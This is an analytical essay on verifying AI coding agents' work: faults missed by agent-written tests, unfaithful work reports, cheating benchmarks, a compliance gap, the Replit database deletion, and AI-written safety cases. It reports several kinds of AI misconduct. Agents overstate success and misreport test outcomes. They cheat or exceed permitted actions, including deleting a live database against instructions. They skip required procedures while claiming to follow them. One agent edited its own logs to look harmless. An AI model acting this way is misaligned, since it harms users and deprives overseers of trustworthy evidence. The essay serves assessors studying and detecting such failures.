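Many faults are also easier to find than those in the studies above. Hamidi and colleagues started with 73,785 faulty programs and removed 43,272 (59%) because the faults were too easy to trigger. A weak set of tests may still catch many of an agent's mistakes, but the assessor is mainly concerned with the faults that remain.

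Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests helps it detect these harder faults. In Konstantinou's experiments, this raised detection from 14% to 25%. On the MBPP tasks, even tests written from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions alone detected 10.6 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests written from the full description plus the code.

Real projects often have no usable description of what a method should do. In Zhao and colleagues' study of misguided tests, the models therefore wrote a description from the faulty code, and the researchers removed the code before asking for tests. The description could have repeated the bug, but it often didn't, because a method's name and context give clues to its purpose.

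| What the model saw when writing tests | Methods with the bug detected, out of 318 (average) |
|---|---|
| Faulty code | 45 (14%) |
| Faulty code and a generated description | 52 (16%) |
| Faulty code, with instructions to look for mistakes first | 54 (17%) |
| Surrounding code only, without the method or a description | 55 (17%) |
| Generated description only | 73 (23%) |
| Description only, written after looking for mistakes | 87 (27%) |

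Replacing the code with a description helped much more than showing the models both. However, about 18% of the best method's tests expected behaviour that neither the faulty nor the repaired version had, compared with 16% when the models worked from the code. Developers would have to investigate these false alarms.

The researchers also read the descriptions that two of the models wrote with the best approach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions gave the correct behaviour for 198 of the 318 methods and repeated the bug for 48. Half of those 48 methods then received at least one misguided test. If an agent derives the specification from its own code, an assessor should therefore check the specification before relying on tests based on it.

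As a narrower remedy, Hamidi and colleagues kept test inputs that triggered a fault and asked a model to write new assertions from the task description, without showing it the code. Fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The largest increase was from 1% to 28.6%, but most of the hard faults still went undetected.

Stronger agents also miss many faults when they work from a specification. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications for 165 command-line applications and asked for complete sets of tests. Each application had an average of 74 mutants, each breaking one requirement. In a separate task, the agents built the applications from the same specifications, and the researchers ran reference tests on the results.

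| Model | Mutants killed by its tests | Its tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests that its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

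The best agents understood the specifications well enough to build programs that passed more than 90% of the reference tests, but their own tests missed nearly half of the mutants. Their tests were usually correct but left out many cases. For example, one specification says that a search command must accept several files. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with only one file, so it missed a mutant that ignored the second file.

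Some assertions were also too weak. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that requested a script for Elvish, a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The test checked only that the script was long and mentioned certain commands, so a mutant that produced a script for a different shell passed.

Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program while it wrote its tests raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Increasing reasoning effort helped more, raising scores from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest tested.

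These mutants are harder to catch than many ordinary faults, because the researchers designed each one to break a single narrow behaviour, and 73% of them fail only one reference test. But the specifications were unusually good. When the researchers replaced the specifications for 30 of the applications with the developers' own documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4%. Writing tests from the specification will therefore help much less in a project with poor requirements.

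The benefit of hiding the code also depends on what caused the mistake. The fault in `capped_rate` is a coding slip, and a model that saw only the requirement would probably test for the right answer. Hiding the code would help less with the blocked-line fault, which came from misreading the requirement, because a new session might misread it too.

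## How often agents' reports of their own work are false

An assessor without time to read an agent's tests may still read its summary of the work. For the infusion pump, the agent claimed more in that summary than it had achieved. Yang and colleagues measured how often agents do this in real projects.

### Unfaithful claims in 435 work reports

The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that contained any. They excluded a few reports that were out of scope or too unclear to classify, which left 435. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another checked the judgements.

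The study called a claim "unfaithful" if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they could support. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim: 62 had one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. The study also scored 2,356 claims individually, and its figures imply that about 480 of them, or one in five, were unfaithful.

The rate could be quite different elsewhere. Developers in SWE-chat worked on public projects and had chosen to publish their logs, and the collection may lack sessions whose results they threw away. The true share of affected reports in the sample may also be higher than 37%, because the records couldn't settle every claim, and the researchers kept reports with unsettled claims in the total without counting those claims as unfaithful.

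To learn what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues turned to a separate set of conversations. In these, a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. The researchers sorted 339 such claims into four categories:

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent tested a plugin with a mock client and said that it should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it. |
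| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14. It had 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one component for silent audio, though nothing had isolated that component as the cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined an older version. |

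Some claims belong to more than one category, so the numbers add up to more than 339.

The 69.3% is a share of the claims that users had caught. A user notices at once when a plugin still hangs, but may never notice an invented test result, so the set could contain too many overstated successes and too few of the other kinds.

Many of the overstatements came from agents that had done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded it to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's request had not been completed. An assessor who asked for the test log would have received a genuine one, which would not have shown the mistake.

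After a user challenged a false claim, correcting it took an average of 4.3 more user turns. The agent's recorded responses and commands took a median of 5.6 minutes and an average of 12.7 minutes, because a few long cases raised the average.

### Why "unsupported" does not mean "fabricated"

The 37.24% includes fabricated records, but also honest errors and claims that may turn out to be true, so it is not the share of reports in which an agent made something up.

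In one of the study's cases, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had examined 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but Biome can print that "Checked" line even when it has found problems, so the agent had no basis for the claim. A later check found a formatting error, which made the claim false as well. Without that error, the claim would have been true but still unsupported.

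If the agent had never run Biome and had written the summary line itself, the record would have been fabricated, and an assessor would discover this by rerunning the tool and comparing the output. The actual mistake would survive that check because the same command would print the same line again, so the assessor would have to know what the line means to catch it.

Among the 339 admitted claims, the misreported observations are the closest to fabrication. In 13 claims (3.8%), the agent misstated whether or when it had done something, or what the action had changed. In 21 (6.2%), it misreported the outcome of a check or claimed an outcome that the output did not establish. Even these include careless readings of real output, such as the Biome case.

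Yang and colleagues did not count a claim as unfaithful just because a test was missing. An agent's claim "I added a retry button" is supported if the code contains a working button, even if nobody has tested it.

### Checking a report against the log

The researchers also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's log. They tested it against a simpler method that gave the same model the same material but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

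| Measure | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Its alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines the two kinds of accuracy for unfaithful claims, does the same for faithful ones, and averages the results.

FaithDetector raised no alarm for 97.8% of faithful claims and 13.0% of unfaithful ones, so the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. An assessor who was 80% sure of a claim would become 97% sure if the detector raised no alarm. A pass from the weak tests described earlier would justify a much smaller change.

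That calculation holds only if the detector has the full log and the log is genuine. The same people wrote the detector's categories and made the judgements it was scored against, so the two may share mistakes. The detector can confirm that 40 tests passed, but not that they would catch a fault, since tests can pass while checking very little.

Yang and colleagues warn against using such a detector carelessly in training. If developers reward a model for reports that the detector doesn't flag, the model could learn to write false claims that the detector misses. It could also learn to report so little, such as only "I edited some files", that its reports would be accurate but useless as evidence.

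### Other rates and what they count

Several other studies have produced figures that appear to measure the same thing but do not.

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents to a customer's written requirements. They checked each coding agent's final report against its logs, what it had built and the feedback it had received. Of 42 reports on agents built from scratch, 6 (14%) claimed to have completed work when these records showed otherwise, as did 3 of 19 (16%) on attempts to improve an existing agent. All nine claimed success. None of the reports that admitted a partial failure made such a false claim, so an admission of failure may be more trustworthy than a claim of success.

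This study counted only contradicted claims, which is one reason its rates are lower than Yang's. Its rates are also a poor guide to how well the products worked. The agents that were built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases their builders had not seen. A builder could pass every example it had, report this accurately, and still deliver an agent that hardly worked.

The delivered agents made false reports too. In another group of tasks, the builders added features to existing agent products. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One agent, which was supposed to document the effects of code changes, declared its run complete even though it left four of its five required types of output empty in every test.

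Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of completed code fixes on AITRAP, an online platform for AI agents. In four cases, the fix was not where the announcement placed it. The title's advice is sound, but the 40% figure is very weak evidence about AI agents:

- In two of the four cases the code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a different directory.
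- In the fourth case the code was there after all, and the authors could not reproduce their own verdict that it was missing. None of the four is therefore a clear case of a fix that didn't exist.
- The authors did the checking themselves, and their disclosure states that the human author operates the account that made the announcements.
- Another of their checks requires the file's last change to be no earlier than the announcement. An honest developer would normally make the fix first and announce it afterwards.

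Epoch AI, a research group, reported a different kind of overstatement in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. So the problem extends to research reports by strong models, but two models on one task are too few to estimate how often it happens.

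Other tests measure cheating, and the rates vary widely by model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

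Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. This counts as cheating, although the agent wrote nothing false. An agent that did a task properly but misreported the number of tests it ran would not be counted as cheating.

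The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether models cheated and whether they admitted it. It used an automated monitor to search records of cybersecurity tests for cheating, which it defined as going outside a task's scope or doing something the rules prohibited. The monitor can miss cases, so its rates are lower limits. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, most of the five models would not admit it when asked. An assessor may therefore learn little from asking an agent whether it followed the rules.

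A report can also mislead by leaving something out. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models repair tasks in which something blocked the work, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. In some runs, the agent could hand the problem to a person by writing a ticket. A language model rated 3,149 of these tickets. Nearly all of them explained the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done and verified. Such a ticket may contain no false statement, but its reader wouldn't know whether the agent had tested its changes.

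| Source | What it counts | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with a claim that the records contradict or cannot support | 435 reports | 37% |
| Wang and colleagues, builders | Reports claiming a completion that the records contradict | 42 and 19 reports | 14% and 16% |
| Wang and colleagues, delivered agents | Runs in which the delivered agent misreported its own results | 33 runs | 39% |
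| Lei and Lei | Announced fixes that the authors did not find in the named file | 10 claims | 40% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tickets with an incomplete account of progress and checks | 3,149 tickets | 36% |
| AISI | Runs with an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity task | Five models | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating on an ordinary task | 25 scenarios per model | 0.8% to 62.8% |

Four of these rates are between 36% and 40%, but they measure different things, so they don't confirm one another. For example, one counts missing details and another counts wrong file names. Yang's figure is the most relevant for an assessor who receives an ordinary work report, because it comes from real work and the researchers checked whole reports.

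Chen and colleagues also found that agents made fewer unsafe requests, such as guessing a password, skipping an existing test or deleting its assertions, when they had a ticket tool and instructions to use it. Without the tool, 3.89% of the blocked runs included an unsafe request, always after the agent had seen enough to show that it needed outside help. With the tool and instructions, the share fell to 0.68%. Agents that have an accepted way to report failure may have less reason to tamper with the evidence of success.

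### Keeping a record and following the procedure

Some instructions specify how to do a task as well as what to produce. An auditor might require an assistant to open every file individually, because a quick summary of the folder could miss an irregular invoice. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models follow such instructions or only agree to them.

In the main experiment, six models were told to check 50 files by reading each one individually, but they also had a tool that processed the files in a batch. Under the default wording, no model followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow it in all ten of its sessions, then used the batch tool in all ten. Shin calls the difference between how often a model agrees and how often it complies the "compliance gap", which was 100 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.

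Compliance varied widely with the type of task:

| Instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before moving to the next | 63% |
| Record the reason for each decision | 97% |

The last row covers the audit trail, where the models readily wrote explanations of their decisions but usually skipped steps that left no mark on the final text. If the same holds for coding agents, a detailed written justification is poor evidence that the agent followed the procedure it describes.

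The experiments don't quite establish that. The 97% and the 0% come from different tasks, so they don't show agents writing false audit trails in the sessions where they skipped the work. The 97% also measures only whether the model recorded a reason, not whether the reason was true.

The 0% compliance rate depended heavily on the wording of the default prompt, "check these files". When Shin instead told the models not to read the files in a batch, four of the six complied at least 90% of the time, but GPT-4o never did. A single correction during the session fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to about 75%.

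Shin gives a mathematical argument for why the gap arises. If training rewards only a model's text, two models that write the same text earn the same reward, even if one did the work and the other didn't. This shows that such training allows a gap, but not that it must produce one. Coding agents also receive rewards for code that passes tests, which depends on more than their text, but those rewards still don't directly measure whether an agent's report is true.

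### Can text alone reveal the difference?

Shin's other argument is that no reader, human or AI, can detect the gap from text alone. It uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let *b* be what the agent did, *y* the text it wrote, and *f*(*y*) a reader's verdict based only on that text. Then:

I(*b*; *f*(*y*)) ≤ I(*b*; *y*)

Here I measures how much information one variable gives about another. The inequality means that a verdict cannot contain more information about the agent's actions than the text does, however skilled the reader is.

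This is correct, but it doesn't establish how much information the text contains. Suppose an agent writes "I read each file individually" in every session but does so in only 30% of them. The sentence then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader can conclude only that it has a 30% chance of being true. If another agent writes the sentence only when it is true, a reader can rely on it completely. The inequality holds for both agents. Text is uninformative only if the agent would have written the same thing whether or not it was true, and finding that out takes an experiment.

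Shin had nine people judge 29 sessions from their text, without seeing the logs. Their verdicts agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. The majority verdict was correct for none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure, while random guessing among the three possible labels would have got about five right.

This result shows that the readers failed to recognise genuine compliance, perhaps because they were suspicious of every session. We can't tell from it how often they would believe a false claim, which is the error that matters more to an assessor.

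AI judges chose the right label 40% to 53% of the time on average, and the best reached 60%. A judge that always answered "compliant" would have scored about 52%, because 15 of the 29 sessions were compliant. That is a higher baseline than the 33% for random guessing that Shin uses. The judges seem to have learned very little from the text, which supports Shin's conclusion for these sessions but not for every agent.

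An assessor also usually has more evidence than the text. The assessor could ask the agent for the last line of each file and compare the answers with the files, which would show whether the agent had obtained their contents. It wouldn't show that the agent had opened the files one at a time, because a batch tool could supply the same lines. Only a log of the agent's tool calls, made by the system that ran them, would show that. Shin reports that a program scoring such logs was right at least 95% of the time.

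The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and Shin was the study's only author. The mathematical point doesn't depend on the model, but current agents may follow procedures much more reliably than these six did, so the 0% figure may not apply to them.

### Invented data at Replit

The best-known incident of an agent misreporting its work happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent from Replit, which offers online programming tools. He described the events on X as they happened.

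Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

He also accused the agent of inventing data and reports to hide bugs, and of lying about the result of a unit test (a test of one small part of a program). In one instance, it had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. An invented test result would be a fabricated record, because it describes an outcome that never occurred.

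Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. Replit also began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones, and worked on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its account of a test more reliable.

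When Lemkin questioned the agent about the deletion, it answered that it had "panicked". This widely reported answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the agent produced it the same way as its earlier false statements, and a user who demands a confession is likely to get one. Yang and colleagues accounted for this problem by checking each admission against the records.

An agent may also change a record after the fact. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged the agent in public. A log that the agent can edit would therefore be poor evidence of what it did.

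These incidents involve false or altered records, whereas the Purolea letter concerned a missing review.

### People falsify evidence too

Frequent false reports by agents would matter less if people's reports were just as bad. Two large frauds show how unreliable human evidence can be.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that cheated in emissions tests. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to recognise when a car was on a test stand. It ran the emissions controls fully during tests but reduced them on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

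The laboratory tests took place, the instruments worked, and the records gave the correct readings. But the readings didn't show what the cars emitted on the road. An inspector who repeated the laboratory test would have got another pass. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions while the cars were being driven. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted the deception, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

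The other fraud involved ordinary false records. Sapa Profiles, an aluminium manufacturer in Oregon, had to test the strength of its metal and certify the results to customers. According to the US Justice Department's 2019 settlement announcement, Sapa employees changed failing results to passing ones for 19 years. They also ran testing machines too fast and cut samples incorrectly.

Some of the metal went into Taurus XL rockets. In 2009 and 2011, the nose cones of two of these rockets failed to separate, and NASA lost the Orbiting Carbon Observatory and Glory satellites, at a cost of more than $700 million. NASA investigators concluded that Sapa's faulty metal had caused both failures. The company agreed to pay $46 million, and a former supervisor of its testing laboratory went to prison for three years.

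An independent laboratory could have exposed Sapa by retesting the metal, just as an assessor can expose an invented test log by rerunning the tests. Retesting would have failed with Volkswagen, because its cars behaved differently during tests. Software from an AI agent could pass a test for a similar reason without anyone having planned it, as the small coding model's patch to Django did.

The two cases show that a human signature doesn't make a test result true, and that false evidence can survive for years in a regulated industry. They don't show that people misreport their work as often as agents do, because both cases are famous for being so serious and neither gives a rate to compare with Yang's 37%. A comparison would require applying the same method to reports by human developers.

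Shin cites one rate for people, from a study of the safety checklists that hospital staff complete for operations. The compliance gap in those audits was 96.5 percentage points, almost as large as Claude Sonnet 4's. The figure covers only one kind of paperwork, but it makes it hard to assume that people who fill in a form have done what the form describes.

The comparison also leaves out scale. The fraud at Sapa needed employees who were willing to falsify results and keep quiet about it for years, at the risk of prison. A coding agent can misread a line of output and write "all clean" without any motive to deceive. A model with that habit may repeat the mistake in every project that uses it.

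## Safety cases written by an AI agent

A false statement in an agent's work report can end up as evidence in a safety case. Assessors often start with the safety case because it explains how the other documents fit together. An agent can also write the safety case, using the files it has just produced.

### The pump's case in Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that came out of the University of York in the 1990s. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, list its elements:

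- A goal is a claim that the case has to support.
- A strategy explains how narrower goals add up to a broader one.
- A solution points to a piece of evidence.
- A context describes the setting or says what a term means.
- Assumptions and justifications record what the authors take for granted and why they chose their approach.

Lines run down from the top goal, through strategies and narrower goals, to the solutions. Contexts sit to the side of the element they explain. For the infusion pump, part of the agent's case might contain the following elements:

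| Element | Text | Source or support |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The pump's software is acceptably safe for use on a hospital ward | Goal 2, and a similar goal for each other hazard |
| Context 1 | The intended use and the list of hazards | The manufacturer's hazard analysis |
| Strategy 1 | Argue over each hazard in turn | Context 1 |
| Goal 2 | The software controls the hazard of a blocked line | Goals 3, 4 and 5 |
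| Context 2 | "The pump shall respond to a blockage within 2 seconds" | The agent's rewording of the requirement |
| Goal 3 | The software responds within 2 seconds | Solution 1: the test log |
| Goal 4 | The tests ran all of the relevant code | Solution 2: the coverage report |
| Goal 5 | The requirement traces to code and to a passing test | Solution 3: the matrix row |

The three seemingly separate supports for Goal 2 all depend on Context 2, where the agent's misreading enters the case, so they fail together. The diagram makes this easy to miss because Context 2 sits at the side, and a reader who follows the lines from Goal 2 down to the evidence never passes through it.

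The argument cites only facts already in the log, the coverage report and the matrix, so it adds no new evidence about the motor. An assessor who has read those documents has no reason to change their beliefs about the motor after reading the case.

A mathematical proof adds no new evidence either, yet it can rightly change a reader's mind by showing what follows from facts the reader already had, because the reader can check every step. But the steps in the pump's safety case use ordinary words, and "respond" means one thing in the requirement and another in the test.

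A safety case can still help an assessor find such a gap. Suppose Context 2 had to quote the approved requirement word for word, from a copy that the agent couldn't edit. Goal 3 would then have to claim that the software stops the motor within 2 seconds, and the assessor could see on the same page that the test offered as evidence checks an alarm instead.

### Paper safety and confirmation bias

Safety engineers were arguing about whether safety cases protect anyone long before AI agents could write them. In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

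Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case should have exposed the danger. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave wrote that safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

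The adviser, QinetiQ, was a separate company, but its organisational independence did not help because it didn't do the reading. The finding also applies to AI agents because they can produce paperwork with so little effort. A long, tidy safety case used to show that somebody had at least spent months on it, but now somebody may only have asked an agent to write it.

Haddon-Cave proposed retaining safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who know the equipment, rather than contractors, write them.

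Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the 1986 experiment on separately written programs, objected to the aim of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her objection would apply even to a shorter or better-written safety case. An author who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson argued that engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

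A coding agent has no career to protect, but a request to "write the safety case for this pump" still tells it to conclude that the pump is safe. Models can show a similar bias towards their own work. Konstantinou and colleagues found this bias in tests that models wrote after writing faulty code.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to build a defence against confirmation bias into the method. They ask authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the case, and to record how they resolved each one. They also say that confidence in the finished argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

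Defeaters can attack different parts of a case. For the pump, they might include these:

| Part of the case | Defeater | How to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | With the line blocked, the motor may keep turning | Block the line on a real pump and measure the motor |
| An inference | An alarm within 2 seconds doesn't show that the motor stopped | Compare the test's assertion with the original requirement |
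| A piece of evidence | The log may come from an earlier version of the code | Rerun the test on the delivered version |

Either of the first two would expose the fault, so the method could have worked here if somebody had thought of the right doubt. The disagreement with Leveson comes down to whether authors will search seriously for reasons to reject a case they are being paid to complete. An agent could satisfy the format by listing ten easy doubts and answering each in a sentence. The standard of indefeasibility doesn't prevent this by itself, because someone has to decide which doubts are credible, and an author who misread the requirement would see no reason to doubt that reading.

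The Nimrod safety case is a single, badly executed example, and a hazard analysis can be done just as carelessly, so it doesn't settle the matter. But Leveson's objection seems right for a safety case that one agent writes alone, with nobody assigned to prove it wrong.

### Using a model to find defeaters

The strongest argument for involving AI models in safety cases is that they can help with this search. Thinking of defeaters takes experience and imagination, and engineers have to repeat the work whenever the design changes. A model can generate dozens of possible defeaters for every version.

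Ikhwantri and colleagues name two systems of this kind. One is *CoDefeater* (2024), by Gohar, Hunter and colleagues. In initial tests on the assurance cases of two systems, language models found defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) that experts had already identified, as well as plausible new ones. These tests are too limited to establish how many serious defeaters a model would miss in a new case. The other system, by Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), supports "eliminative argumentation", a method that builds confidence in a claim by removing its defeaters.

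Even so, accepting a defeater from an untrusted author is much safer than accepting a claim. If a model suggests that the alarm test provides no evidence about the motor, the assessor can check by reading the test. Whether the objection is right doesn't depend on who raised it. A bad suggestion wastes a few minutes, but a bad claim that the assessor accepts could harm a patient. The wasted time does add up if most suggestions are poor, and tired reviewers may start dismissing good ones.

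An absence of defeaters is much weaker evidence. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a case is sound, and a model would find a valid objection to half of all unsound cases. If the model finds none, the odds that the case is sound rise from 4:1 to 8:1, and the assessor's belief rises to 89%. If the model shares any misreading behind the case, it would find no objection whether or not the case is sound, and the assessor's belief should stay at 80%. A long list of resolved defeaters has the same weakness, because it may omit the one that would show the case is unsound.

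The resolutions also need evidence. If the agent answers "the motor may keep turning" with "the blockage test passed", it has only cited the same log again. A useful answer would need new evidence, such as a measurement of the motor.

### What studies of machine-written cases have measured

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) is a memorandum by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA. Ikhwantri and Marijan cite it when they discuss reliability and explainability in certification. They warn that a generated argument may look structurally valid but lack logical coherence or omit essential links to evidence.

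They then looked for measurable differences between 46 cases written by people and 217 written by models, mostly GPT-4o. They treated each case as a network, with claims and evidence as points and the support between them as lines. They used graph neural networks, which learn from both the text at each point and the pattern of lines, to predict whether a person or a model had written each case.

The best of these programs classified about 97% of the test cases correctly. This is less impressive than it sounds, for several reasons:

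- The test set had 61 machine cases and 11 human ones, so a program that always answered "machine" would have been right 85% of the time.
- Of the 46 human cases, 39 came from a single drone project and used a different format from GSN. No machine-written cases came from that project, so the programs may have learned to recognise its subject or format.
- The machine cases originally had no lines between their elements. GPT-4o added these for the study, and the programs may have detected the effects of that step, as Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge.
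- When they analysed which features mattered, the lines had little influence on the verdicts compared with the text.

The result therefore gives only weak support to the idea that machine-written arguments have a recognisable structure.

A second experiment hid the structure and asked programs to judge which pairs of elements belonged together. The scores below give the chance that a program rates a real link above a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the tests used human-written cases.

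| Program | Learned from human cases | Learned from machine cases | Learned from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniGraph (text and structure) | 0.855 | 0.667 | 0.868 |
| GraphSAGE (text and structure) | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (text only) | 0.588 | 0.592 | 0.570 |

Programs that learned from machine cases did much worse, even though there were over three times as many of them. GPT-4o apparently linked claims and evidence differently from the human authors. But the drone cases complicate this comparison too, because the machine cases included none.

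The study also compared the model's safety cases with human-written ones for the same products. The model reproduced 99% of the human elements in one collection and 75% in the other, but its links between elements matched the human ones much less closely, with F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.50. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the model captures content more reliably than structure.

The figures for content probably mean very little. The study's measure pairs each human element with a machine element if one is available, however different the wording, so the score depends mainly on how many elements the model wrote. In the first collection, machine cases were longer than human ones on average (16 elements against 12), so nearly every human element could be paired. In the second they were shorter (17 against 24), and 17 is about 71% of 24, close to the reported 75%. The average similarity of the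 texts was only 0.04 in one collection and 0.11 in the other, on a scale where 1 means the same.

An assessor who receives a safety case from an agent already knows that a machine wrote it and needs to find out whether its conclusion is true. Ikhwantri and Marijan state that their programs don't assess the quality of a case.

The industrial study by Ikhwantri and colleagues came closer to real use. An agent drafted 70 cases for a wildfire monitoring product whose manufacturer must comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital parts. The manufacturer may assess this product itself. Small companies often have no compliance staff, and the relevant facts are scattered across design documents, test reports and internal records.

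The agent began with one of seven legal requirements and a short description of the product. It searched the company's files, read the passages it found and refined its search. When it judged it had enough material, it wrote a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. The model ran on local computers, so the confidential files never went to an outside service.

The agent cited a source for 307 (86%) of the 356 pieces of evidence in the 70 cases, but the researchers did not check whether the evidence was correct or measure how much time the agent saved. The other 49 pieces may be the more useful result, because each points to a place where the company may lack documentation.

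The automatic checker judged whether evidence supported a claim. It learned from the agent's own safety cases, using real pairs of evidence and claim as good examples and mismatched pairs as bad ones. In a small test on records from an independent auditor, the best version judged 21 of 24 pairs correctly (88%).

The mismatched pairs also made the training task fairly easy. A model that learns to reject evidence about passwords for a claim about software updates may still accept evidence that is on the right subject but doesn't prove the claim. Such a model would probably accept the pump's log, because "blockage response occurred within 2 seconds" almost perfectly matches the claim "responds to a blockage within 2 seconds".

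The company's product owner, who co-authored the study, reviewed 60 of the judgements from several versions of the checker and considered only 42% of the best version's judgements technically correct. That is far below the 88% from the audit records, although the two figures come from different samples and the product owner could answer "unsure". With results this far apart, an assessor shouldn't rely on the checker to decide whether evidence supports a claim.

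Neither study tested whether readers could distinguish machine-written cases for safe systems from machine-written cases for unsafe ones. Such an experiment would directly measure the likelihood ratio of a machine-written case.

### When a model helps to test itself

When AI developers release a new model, they publish a system card, a document similar to a safety case that describes the model's abilities, the safety tests it went through, and the developer's reasons for releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, disclosed that the model had helped produce some of this evidence about itself.

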